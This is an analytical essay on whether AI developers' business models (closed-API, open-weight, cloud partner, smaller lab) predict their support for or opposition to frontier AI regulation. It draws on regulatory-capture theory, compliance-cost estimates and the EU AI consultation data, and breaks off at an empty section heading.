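# Whether developers' business models predict their stance on frontier AI regulation

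## The question, the companies and the kinds of rule at issue

In September 2026 Anthropic was backing a Massachusetts proposal to make large AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess their models' catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, although all three companies sell access to models whose inner workings they keep private.

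These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to build them, and those companies disagree about how strictly governments should regulate the models. Some ask for outside testing and for a government power to stop dangerous releases, while others warn that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. When a developer asks for regulation, legislators therefore have to decide whether the request is a warning about danger from people who know the technology or an attempt to gain an advantage over competitors.

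On the commercial reading, known as the capture hypothesis, companies support regulation when they expect it to favour them over competitors. If a yearly audit cost ten million dollars, for example, a developer with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might not survive. Similarly, a ban on publishing a model's parameters would not burden a developer that never publishes them. If the hypothesis is right, a developer's business model (how it earns money from AI) should be a strong predictor of which rules it will support.

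The rival explanation is that a company's positions follow from its leaders' beliefs about the risks and from its safety identity. A company's safety identity is its public and internal commitment to being the careful developer, as shown in its founding purpose, governance, hiring and marketing. On this account, two companies with the same source of income can disagree about a bill, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Massachusetts. That one disagreement is weak evidence, though, because the two companies also differ in their customers and investors, and a reputation for care may bring in business.

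OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that OpenAI gave away its first language model, GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages, and kept GPT-3 and later models closed. OpenAI's stated reason was that larger models could do harm, for instance in influence campaigns. Other observers pointed out that OpenAI became secretive at about the time its models became worth money. Both explanations fit these events, so the useful cases are those in which a company's financial interests conflict with its stated beliefs.

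### What counts as regulatory capture

The word "capture" comes from an older literature on railways, airlines and broadcasting, and writers on AI use it loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a demanding definition. Regulation suffers capture when it moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should, in their view, show three things:

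- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Other definitions of capture are much looser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article that warns of capture in AI policy, cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who says capture can mean any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would count all successful lobbying as capture.

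Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, take a middle course in defining capture for AI. They require a policy outcome that is against the public interest and that resulted from industry influence on policymakers. They also note that most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean only that established companies back strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out, whereas the academic definition also covers companies that lobby to weaken rules. This difference causes a good deal of confusion.

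Ordinary lobbying against a rule therefore fits the capture hypothesis poorly, even when it counts as capture in the academic sense. Almost any account of business would predict that companies oppose costly rules, whereas the capture hypothesis makes the more surprising claim that companies ask for such rules because the rules will burden others more. A company that asks legislators to drop an audit requirement may still damage the public interest, and most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent regulation than about excessive regulation.

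Support for a rule that happens to be profitable is the other thing people mistake for capture. Carpenter and Moss call an industry's gain from a regulation "deeply insufficient" evidence of capture, because the gain may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public. In one of their examples, the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust after paying to comply with them. He inferred that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limits would also explain why the firms stopped asking. They also quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed".

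That warning applies to AI. Nearly any rule for frontier models will suit some developers better than others, so a critic can always find one that benefited afterwards and claim it was behind the rule. People who allege capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations from corporate figures, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so.

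The capture hypothesis is about a company's motive and regulatory capture is about an outcome, so they need separate evidence. The hypothesis could be true of a company that backs an excellent law for selfish reasons. Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Company positions on bills are evidence of intent and action, but they can't show by themselves that a law harms the public.

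### Four ways to earn money from a model

A trained model consists of weights, the many numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A company's decisions about its weights shape most of its business.

Closed-API developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through their own service. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading examples of closed-API developers. Their AI income comes from subscriptions to their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, and from usage fees charged to businesses that build on the models.

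Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that others can download, run and modify the models. Björkegren points out that these developers usually withhold the training data and code, which makes "open weight" more accurate than the common name "open source". Meta started the current wave in 2023 with its Llama models, and Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China followed. Since the weights are free, these developers need other sources of revenue. Meta had advertising, Alibaba has cloud computing and online retail, and Mistral and DeepSeek charge for versions they host themselves.

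Open-weight developers put price pressure on closed-API developers. Björkegren cites two studies in which open-weight models cost 70 to 90 per cent less to use than closed models of equal capability. A closed-API developer therefore has a commercial reason to welcome limits on open weights, whatever it believes about their dangers. Those dangers are still a serious argument for limits, because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot repair flaws in copies it doesn't control.

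Cloud partners rent out computing power. They also host other developers' models or invest in those developers, often while offering their own models. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Cloud partners earn money when customers run models on their machines, whether the weights are open or closed.

Smaller labs have far less revenue and computing power than the leading companies. Cohere, of Toronto, makes no consumer chatbot and installs its models privately on its customers' own infrastructure. BetaKit (2026) reports that its Command A models run on two graphics processors and that a co-founder, Nick Frosst, puts its training costs "orders of magnitude" below those of some competitors. Cohere cannot see the data that pass through an installed model or switch the model off, so a rule requiring developers to monitor use would conflict with how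 its product works. Cohere is small only relative to the leading companies, since its planned merger with the German company Aleph Alpha values the pair at about $20 billion. Reflection, an American start-up that set out to build open-weight models, is another smaller lab.

Several companies fit more than one group, so someone who wants to defend the capture hypothesis can wait for a company's position and then pick the line of business that explains it. The classification therefore has to come first. The table below groups each company by its main commercial route for AI, and uses size only where a lab has not yet built a large business around either access or published weights.

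| Company | Groups it fits | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed-API; has also published weights (gpt-oss) | Closed-API developer |
| Anthropic | Closed-API | Closed-API developer |
| Google | Cloud partner and closed-API; also publishes weights (Gemma) | Cloud partner |
| Microsoft | Cloud partner; also builds its own models | Cloud partner |
| Amazon | Cloud partner; also builds its own models | Cloud partner |
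| Meta | Open-weight in its Llama period, closed later | Open-weight developer until its move to closed models, closed developer afterwards |
| Mistral | Open-weight and smaller lab | Open-weight developer |
| Alibaba | Open-weight; also rents out computing power | Open-weight developer |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | Open-weight developer |
| Cohere | Smaller lab; private installation | Smaller lab |
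| Reflection | Smaller lab and open-weight | Smaller lab |

Google and Mistral are hard to classify. Google sells its own closed models through the same cloud business that hosts other companies' models, so its position on a bill is evidence about both groups. Mistral could be grouped with the smaller labs, but it found its market by publishing its models' weights.

### What the rules would require

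Most proposals to regulate frontier AI apply only above a threshold of revenue, spending or training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). The Massachusetts bill, for example, places its duties on "large frontier developers", according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* (2026). A threshold can reverse a law's commercial effect, because a fixed cost that would otherwise weigh most on the smallest lab falls entirely on the leaders if the threshold is high. Companies therefore fight over where to set it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to raise the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

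Above the threshold, the arguments concern eight kinds of rule.

- Published safety frameworks. A developer writes down how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publishes the document, and answers to the state if it breaks its own commitments.
- Incident reports. A developer must tell a public body when something goes seriously wrong. Anthropic proposes a 15-day limit for reporting stolen weights, according to Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*.
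- Outside audits. These come in two forms that differ greatly in cost. An auditor may check once a year whether a developer followed its own framework, as Illinois now requires, or an evaluator may test how dangerous the model is, whatever the framework contains.
- Licensing, or a power to block a release. Under licensing a developer needs permission before it deploys a model. Under a blocking power it can go ahead unless an agency or a court stops it.
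- Liability. These rules settle who pays after harm has occurred, and whether a developer answers for what somebody else did with its model. The second point matters most to companies that publish weights, since they lose control of the model on the day of release.
- Duties on cloud providers. A company that rents out computing power would have to know who its customers are and, in some versions, report very large training runs.
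- Limits on open weights. Proposals range from security requirements for weights to a ban on publishing those of sufficiently powerful models.
- Preemption. A federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption by a strong federal standard raises the level of protection in most states; preemption by a weak one lowers it in the states that had gone further.

### Why "for or against" is too coarse

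Pielemeier and colleagues compared the major policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the five can't be ranked simply from strict to lax. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a model posing a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wants a federal testing centre but leaves open whether it could halt a release. It also wants every state law to require independent audits. Google wants developers to certify their own models to a body that industry pays for and government supervises. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint goes further than Google's by asking for licences for both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release but proposes that, during training, companies provide the government with partly trained models and technical staff.

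Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that OpenAI prefers the Illinois law, with its annual audit, and objects to evaluations of danger every 120 days in Massachusetts. Classifying the company simply as for or against regulation would leave out the most important information, which is what rules it objects to.

A better measure attaches each position to a named bill at a given date and places it on a five-step scale:

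1. Opposes: the company asks lawmakers to reject the bill.
2. Opposes unless amended: it names changes that would end its opposition.
3. Neutral: it states that it takes no side, or comments without asking for a vote either way.
4. Supports: it publicly asks for the bill to pass.
5. Drafts or sponsors: it writes the text, or formally puts its name behind the bill as a promoter.

Silence gets no score, because a company that keeps quiet may be leaving the work to a trade association.

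The scale measures how far a company commits itself to a bill, not how strict the bill is. The top score needs the most careful reading, because a company that writes a bill also chooses what to leave out. Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 scores five out of five. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who wrote that Congress should override state law on AI safety only with a very strong federal standard, and that the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz answered that the draft's standard was nothing like strong enough to justify its preemption of state law. On his reading, the bill could have left some states with weaker rules than they might have written for themselves.

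## What each explanation predicts

Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's draft bill fits both explanations. A company looking for an advantage might write a weak federal standard that displaces stronger state laws, but so might a company that sincerely wants federal rules and thinks a tougher bill could not pass. Telling the explanations apart requires working out in advance what each predicts, then looking for rules on which their predictions differ.

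### Why a company would ask for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mostly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Companies lack the state's power to compel people, and Stigler listed four things an industry might use that power to get: a subsidy, control over who may enter the business, action against substitutes, and fixed prices. He expected established firms to prefer control over entry to cash. For example, he argued that American oil refiners got import quotas instead of a subsidy because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner.

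Requiring a licence to train frontier models would be a form of control over entry. Stigler's point about substitutes and complements matters just as much for AI. He wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine and encourage the production of bread. Open-weight models are a substitute for a closed-API developer's product, but they are more like a complement to the business of a cloud partner, which rents out the computers they run on.

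Stigler tested his theory on state weight limits for trucks, which by 1930 were taking freight from the railways. He reasoned that railways would press hardest for low limits in states where their average haul was short, that farmers with trucks would resist, and that states with good roads would allow heavier trucks. Across 48 states, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

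Stigler overstated his case, as a retrospective in ProMarket argues, and he admitted in his article that some regulations plainly hurt the industries they cover. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts his view that rules with real benefits for health or safety can still reduce competition. For example, proving that a new drug works is costly, and large drug companies can handle that cost far better than small ones.

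One part of Stigler's argument complicates the capture hypothesis. He observed that small firms tend to get favourable terms because they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the 1959 oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators will exempt small labs, which will remove much of what a large developer could hope to gain from regulation.

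Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. They imagined a dominant firm that sets the price, surrounded by small firms that accept it. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It profits if the price it can charge for its old level of output rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, it is enough that

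ΔMC / (1 + d / (e × (1 − s))) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities d and e measure responses to a one per cent price rise: d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases, and e is the percentage by which small firms increase their output. With invented values of d = 1, e = 2 and s = 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the rule must raise the small firms' marginal cost by more than twice as much as the dominant firm's average cost. As s approaches 1, the divisor grows without limit, because a firm that already has nearly the whole market gains little by raising the small firms' costs.

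Raising rivals' costs is safer for a dominant firm than a price war, because the firm doesn't have to lose money first and can gain even if no rival goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman add that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing. They also show that, in an industry that is hard to enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase total profits if buyers have no good alternative.

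The fit with AI is imperfect. A yearly audit costs the same however many customers a developer has, so it does not change marginal cost. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. A fixed cost can harm rivals in other ways, by keeping a start-up from entering, pushing a weak firm out, or using up money that a firm would have spent on its next model.

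Neither theory leaves much room for people who want a rule because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle included them in his 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists*. As a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, he had expected industry to welcome his efforts to remove costly ones, but some industry representatives feared he would succeed. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they can then sell illegal liquor without competition. Yandle thought the most successful arrangements of this kind need a real public concern that the law addresses.

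Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but an AI company may be both. Its leaders can fear catastrophe and also notice that a law would hurt a competitor. Their support for the law would look the same whichever motive mattered more.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety law costs every frontier developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, and 3.3 per cent for one with $600 million. People who accuse large AI companies of wanting regulation usually have this difference in mind.

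But the large developer also has to earn back its own $20 million. Suppose the affected rivals lose 10 per cent of their sales because of the law, half of those sales go to the large developer, and it keeps 40 per cent of its extra revenue as profit. If the only affected rival has $600 million in sales, it loses $60 million. The large developer gains $30 million of that and makes $12 million in profit. The law leaves it $8 million worse off, so it should oppose the law.

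If there are ten such rivals, with $6 billion in sales between them, the same calculation shows the large developer gaining $120 million. It should then support the law, which leaves it with a net gain of $100 million. It breaks even if the affected sales total $1 billion.

The cost must therefore be heavy enough to hurt each rival, and the rivals' combined sales must be large enough to make hurting them worthwhile. These conditions rarely occur together in frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on requiring approval for frontier models, put the capital needed to train one at around $100 million and growing, which is already too much for most firms. The example also depends heavily on the guess about lost sales. If the ten rivals lost only 1 per cent of their sales, the large developer would gain $12 million and should go back to opposing the law.

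If the law exempted developers with less than $1 billion in revenue, the ten rivals would pay nothing and lose no sales because of it. The large developer would still pay its $20 million, would gain nothing in return, and might lose customers to the exempt companies. On the capture hypothesis, it should then oppose the law or ask for a lower threshold. A partial exemption would leave it part of the gain. California's SB 53, for example, places some duties on all frontier developers and others only on the large ones, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

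Advocates of strict rules often want narrow coverage for reasons unrelated to competition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to present a structured argument that a system is safe. The paper describes it as an advantage that this requirement would fall on a few well-resourced companies that can absorb the cost, because a regulator could then review each case promptly and thoroughly.

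A company above the threshold can still gain an advantage, but only over competitors that are also above it. If one leading developer already pays for outside testing and another doesn't, a law that requires testing adds little to the first company's costs and much more to the second's. The capture hypothesis depends on this expected cost advantage, the gain a company expects because a rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company. Size is one source of this advantage, and existing spending on testing is another.

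### Published estimates of compliance costs

The invented $20 million is far above most published estimates. The most detailed estimate for large models comes from The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models. It assumes that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model, plus an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^24 calculations, the total is about €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent.

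The smaller model's share is therefore about 19 times as large, as the capture hypothesis requires. The amounts are still tiny compared with the cost of training. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules than those then under negotiation, so it had a reason to find low costs, although it made assumptions that raised its estimates, such as San Francisco salaries. Its figures are also for a draft of the Act, not the final version.

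Other estimates of the Act's compliance costs are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that compliance could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and an estimate by Koh and colleagues of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These don't really contradict The Future Society's figures. An AI system can be a modest product built on someone else's model, so €400,000 may be a large part of its budget but a trivial part of a frontier developer's.

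In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, across zero to 15 companies. That is 333 hours per company if there are 15, or 1,000 if there are five. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations replied that the estimate was far too low. The head of Pundi X, a payments company, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

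Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill for New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would require of a frontier developer. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $100.61 an hour, the wage a Californian state assessment used for lawyers, even the highest first-year estimate would cost about $283,000, or 0.05 per cent of $600 million.

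Asking chatbots for estimates is a weak method, and Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, called his earlier estimates of this kind "heroic". New York has since amended the bill to define a large developer by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 is little help in estimating developers' costs, because it includes expenses for state bodies such as the Labor Commissioner, and the size of those expenses is often unknown.

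Still, The Future Society, which wanted more regulation, and Rinehart, who was criticising it, both estimated paperwork costs that a frontier developer would hardly notice. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. A start-up that can raise that much will not fail because of the cost of a safety report. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that high fixed costs and low running costs already push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, though they also named strategic lobbying as a threat to competition.

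This makes the popular version of the capture hypothesis, in which big companies use paperwork requirements to burden small ones, rather implausible for frontier developers. The hypothesis is more plausible where a rule can delay a release, create open-ended liability or ban a business model. The published estimates mostly leave out these kinds of costs.

### Why the kind of rule matters

A rule might require developers to be able to shut down every copy of their models. A closed-API developer could comply by switching off its service, because the model runs on its own servers or a partner's. An open-weight developer might be unable to comply however much it spent, and so might Cohere, because neither controls the copies on other people's machines. Such a rule would come close to the mandatory standard that Salop and Scheffman described, which costs one firm almost nothing and excludes another.

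The design of penalties can favour either side. SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, proposed fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the maximum first fine under SB 1047 would have been $100 million. Fines tied to compute therefore fall hardest on the leading developers, and a $1 million cap hardly affects them.

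Cloud partners have regulatory exposure that other developers lack. The Commerce Department's proposal covered companies with large computing clusters as well as model developers (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Omaar warned that the proposal could burden open-source projects.

The four groups' commercial interests mostly coincide on preemption. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Each difference between state laws adds legal work, and trade groups say that small firms suffer most from it. S&P Global quotes a statement from the App Association about companies that lack the resources to follow "50 different compliance regimes". *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar case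 for start-ups and open-source developers, in which the firm has a financial interest. Any developer that cares only about costs should want a single, weak federal law.

### The predictions side by side

According to the belief explanation, a company's leaders judge a rule mainly by how dangerous they think frontier models are and whether the rule would reduce that danger, and only secondarily by who pays for it. Leaders who expect catastrophe without regulation should support strict rules, even ones that cost their own company more than its rivals, and oppose a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated should oppose strict rules, including those that would hurt their competitors.

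The evidence for a company's beliefs has to be independent of its position on the bill. Otherwise every supporter would count as worried and every opponent as unworried, and the belief explanation could never be shown to be wrong.

The table gives the commercial prediction for each group of companies. The last column gives the prediction for any company whose leaders are seriously worried about catastrophe. A dagger marks cells where one explanation predicts support and the other predicts opposition. Each rule covers every frontier developer unless otherwise noted in its row.

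| Kind of rule | Closed-API developer | Open-weight developer | Cloud partner | Smaller lab | Belief explanation: a worried company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Supports |
| Incident reports | Indifferent | Opposes † | Indifferent | Opposes if it installs models privately † | Supports |
| Outside tests of every developer's models | Supports | Opposes † | Unclear | Opposes † | Supports |
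| Outside tests for large developers only | Opposes † | Opposes if covered † | Opposes † | Supports | Supports |
| Licensing or a power to block releases | Supports | Opposes † | Unclear | Opposes † | Supports |
| Liability for other people's misuse | Unclear | Opposes † | Opposes † | Opposes † | Supports |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Indifferent | Indifferent | Opposes † | Indifferent | Supports |
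| Limits on open weights | Supports | Opposes † | Opposes † | Opposes if it publishes weights † | Supports |
| A weak federal law that preempts state laws | Supports † | Supports † | Supports † | Supports † | Opposes |

Some of these cells are judgement calls. "Unclear" means a company's interests conflict. For example, licensing would protect a cloud partner's own models but also reduce the number of developers who rent its machines. "Indifferent" cells have no dagger because they make poor tests. A company with nothing at stake may support a safety rule simply to look good.

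The column for closed-API developers has only two daggers, although critics accuse these companies of capture most often. Both explanations predict that a worried closed-API developer will support licensing or limits on open weights, so its support doesn't favor either one. Its position on outside tests required only of large developers, or on a weak federal law that would preempt state laws, does help distinguish between them.

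The Massachusetts proposal belongs in the row on tests for large developers. Anthropic's support for it therefore counts against the simple commercial prediction, while OpenAI's and Google's opposition fits it. Anthropic's support would be stronger evidence if the bill cost Anthropic as much as it cost its competitors. If Anthropic already does most of the required testing, the bill could still give it an advantage.

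Open-weight developers have daggers in most rows, but they pose a different difficulty. People who fear that criminals will misuse a model are unlikely to publish its weights, so few companies both worry about misuse and release weights. Beliefs about safety also vary more than the last column allows. Someone may sincerely think the greater danger is a few companies controlling the technology, and defend open weights for that reason.

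For a company whose leaders aren't worried, the last column reverses, so different cells distinguish the explanations. If such a company sells closed models, the capture hypothesis predicts that it will support licensing and limits on open weights, while the belief explanation predicts that it will oppose them. If it campaigned for licensing, that would be very good evidence of capture.

### Other possible causes

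Three other features of a company could produce the same patterns. One is exposure to lawsuits. A developer that faces many claims, or has many users who might bring them, has reason to oppose new liability and to want a federal standard it can cite in court. It would then look like a company seeking preemption for commercial reasons, although its main concern would be damages. If lawsuits are the cause, the developer should oppose new liability most strongly and licensing much less.

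The kind of customer matters too. Companies that buy AI for banks or hospitals may want proof that an outsider has tested it, so a developer that sells to them can use a mandatory audit as a selling point. A developer with a mass consumer product benefits less from an audit and worries more about rules on what its assistant may say.

Another explanation is that companies avoid opposing the current administration's policy because they want contracts, permits for data centres or relief from export controls. If so, many companies should change position in the same direction soon after an election. An election doesn't change a company's business model and probably doesn't change its leaders' estimates of the risk.

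Positions on bills also miss much of companies' influence. Wei and colleagues found that experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. A company that persuades legislators not to propose a rule will have no recorded position on it.

### How little eight companies can show

Stigler had 48 states to compare, but only about eight to eleven companies matter for frontier AI, depending on which ones are counted. Suppose four closed-API developers and four open-weight developers take positions on a bill, and four of the eight support it. If business model had nothing to do with support, all 70 possible sets of four supporters would be equally likely. Only one of those sets consists entirely of closed-API developers, so a perfect split in the predicted direction would arise by chance 1 time in 70, or 1.4 per cent of the time. Such a split would be fairly good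 evidence that business model and support are related.

One exception on each side greatly weakens the evidence that business model predicts support. If four of eight developers support the bill, there are 70 possible combinations of supporters. With four developers of each type, 16 of those combinations contain three closed-API developers and one open-weight developer (four choices of the missing closed-API developer times four choices of the open-weight supporter). Including the perfect split, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong in 17 of 70 cases, or about a quarter of the time.

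Small decisions about classification can change these numbers a lot. If the closed-API developer that opposed the bill also had a cloud business, as Google does, an analyst who knew its position might move it into the other group. All three remaining closed-API developers would then support the bill, compared with one of the five other companies, and the chance figure would drop from 17 in 70 to 5 in 70.

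Testing several explanations on the same companies also makes a chance match more likely. If five candidate causes each divide the eight companies four against four, the probability that at least one matches the supporters perfectly by chance can be as high as 5 in 70. Including more bills adds limited evidence, because a company that takes the same position on ten bills still counts as only one case. The companies also aren't independent of each other, since some have invested in others.

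## Systematic studies of which firms want regulation

Other industries have many more firms than frontier AI, so studying them is more likely to show which firms support regulation and why. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, argued that some firms support climate regulation because they expect it to cost their competitors more than it costs them. Perlman (2020), in *For Safety or Profit?*, applied the same logic of raising rivals' costs to agrochemical companies, arguing that a company may want stricter safety standards for older pesticides if the standards will push farmers towards its newer, patented ones.

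Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, argued that a firm's strategy also depends on how likely it thinks regulation is. A firm that expects to lose from regulation but thinks it is coming may stop fighting and bargain over the terms. Meckling called this hedging, and AI companies may do it too. For example, OpenAI's preference for the Illinois audit over the Massachusetts evaluations may be a hedge rather than real support for audits.

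To test such arguments on AI developers, a researcher would need to know each company's position on a specific rule, how much the rule would cost it compared with its competitors, and what its leaders believed about the danger before anyone proposed the rule. Leaving out beliefs could be very misleading. Companies whose leaders fear open weights will tend to keep their own weights private, so they would gain from limits on open weights, but they would support those limits even if they didn't care about the gain.

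### Influence is a separate question

Most research on AI companies and regulation asks whether the industry gets its way. That is different from asking whether business models predict positions.

Whether developers' business models predict their positions on a bill is a separate question from how much influence developers have over it. If every developer, open and closed, asked a legislature to drop a bill and it did, the industry would have had a lot of influence, but knowing a company's business model would not have helped predict its position. If all the closed-API developers supported a bill, all the open-weight developers opposed it, and the legislature ignored them, business model would have predicted every position even though no company had any influence.

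Influence still matters, because positions have little practical importance if nobody in government listens to them.

### Worry about AI and support for strict rules

The closest thing to a statistical test of companies' preferences is *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), which analysed responses to a consultation that the European Commission held between February and June 2020, the year before it proposed the AI Act. The Commission received 1,216 responses. Tallberg and his co-authors excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505, including 52 from the technology sector.

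Each respondent received two scores from 1 to 5. The concern score averaged six answers about whether AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make it harder to compensate victims, or be inaccurate. The stringency score averaged six answers about how important it was to have mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety.

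| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred stringency |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses worried less than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important on average. This is some evidence against the idea that companies simply oppose regulation, though not strong evidence, because answering a questionnaire doesn't commit a company to anything.

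Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower than other businesses on concern, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. On stringency they averaged 4.06, against 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.4). Tallberg and colleagues conclude that technology firms wanted rules as strict as other businesses did despite worrying less, possibly because they value a predictable legal environment.

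If that were right, it would count against the belief explanation, under which less worry should mean less support for rules. But I don't think such a small sample is enough to show it.

A p-value of 0.4 on a gap of 0.16 implies a standard error of about 0.19. The true gap could therefore plausibly range from technology firms wanting rules half a point laxer to wanting them 0.2 points stricter. Half a point is more than the gap between businesses and academic institutions in the table.

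Non-governmental organisations scored 0.68 points above businesses on concern and 0.54 points above them on stringency. The other groups show a similar ratio, so an extra point of concern goes with roughly 0.8 points of stringency. If this held among businesses, technology firms' lower concern would lead them to prefer rules about 0.3 points laxer. That gap is well within the plausible range, so the result is also compatible with the belief explanation.

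An average can also hide a split. If half the technology firms scored 5 on stringency and half scored 3, the average would be the same as if all had scored 4. The capture hypothesis predicts such a split, between companies that a rule would help and those it would hurt. The estimate of technology firms' concern varied considerably, which Tallberg and colleagues take as a sign that these firms differ more among themselves than other businesses do. They did not divide the technology firms by business model.

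They did compare countries by the strength of their commercial AI sectors, using an index that covers AI start-ups, investment and listed companies. The predicted stringency score for businesses was 4.4 in the country with the weakest sector and 4.1 in the one with the strongest. If the capture hypothesis is right, firms in strong sectors might be expected to want stricter rules, as a barrier against weaker competitors. But the difference is small, and a country's index score is a poor measure of any one company's expected cost advantage, since a French aerospace manufacturer and a French AI start-up would get the same score.

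The study does not estimate what the requirements would cost each respondent. Its measure of concern is also not independent of its measure of preferences, because respondents answered both sets of questions on the same form, and a company that wanted light rules had a reason to play down the risks. The consultation took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. None of the six requirements was a licence, a limit on open weights or a duty to test for catastrophic risks, the rules that would divide frontier developers most.

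### Whether companies use rules against competitors

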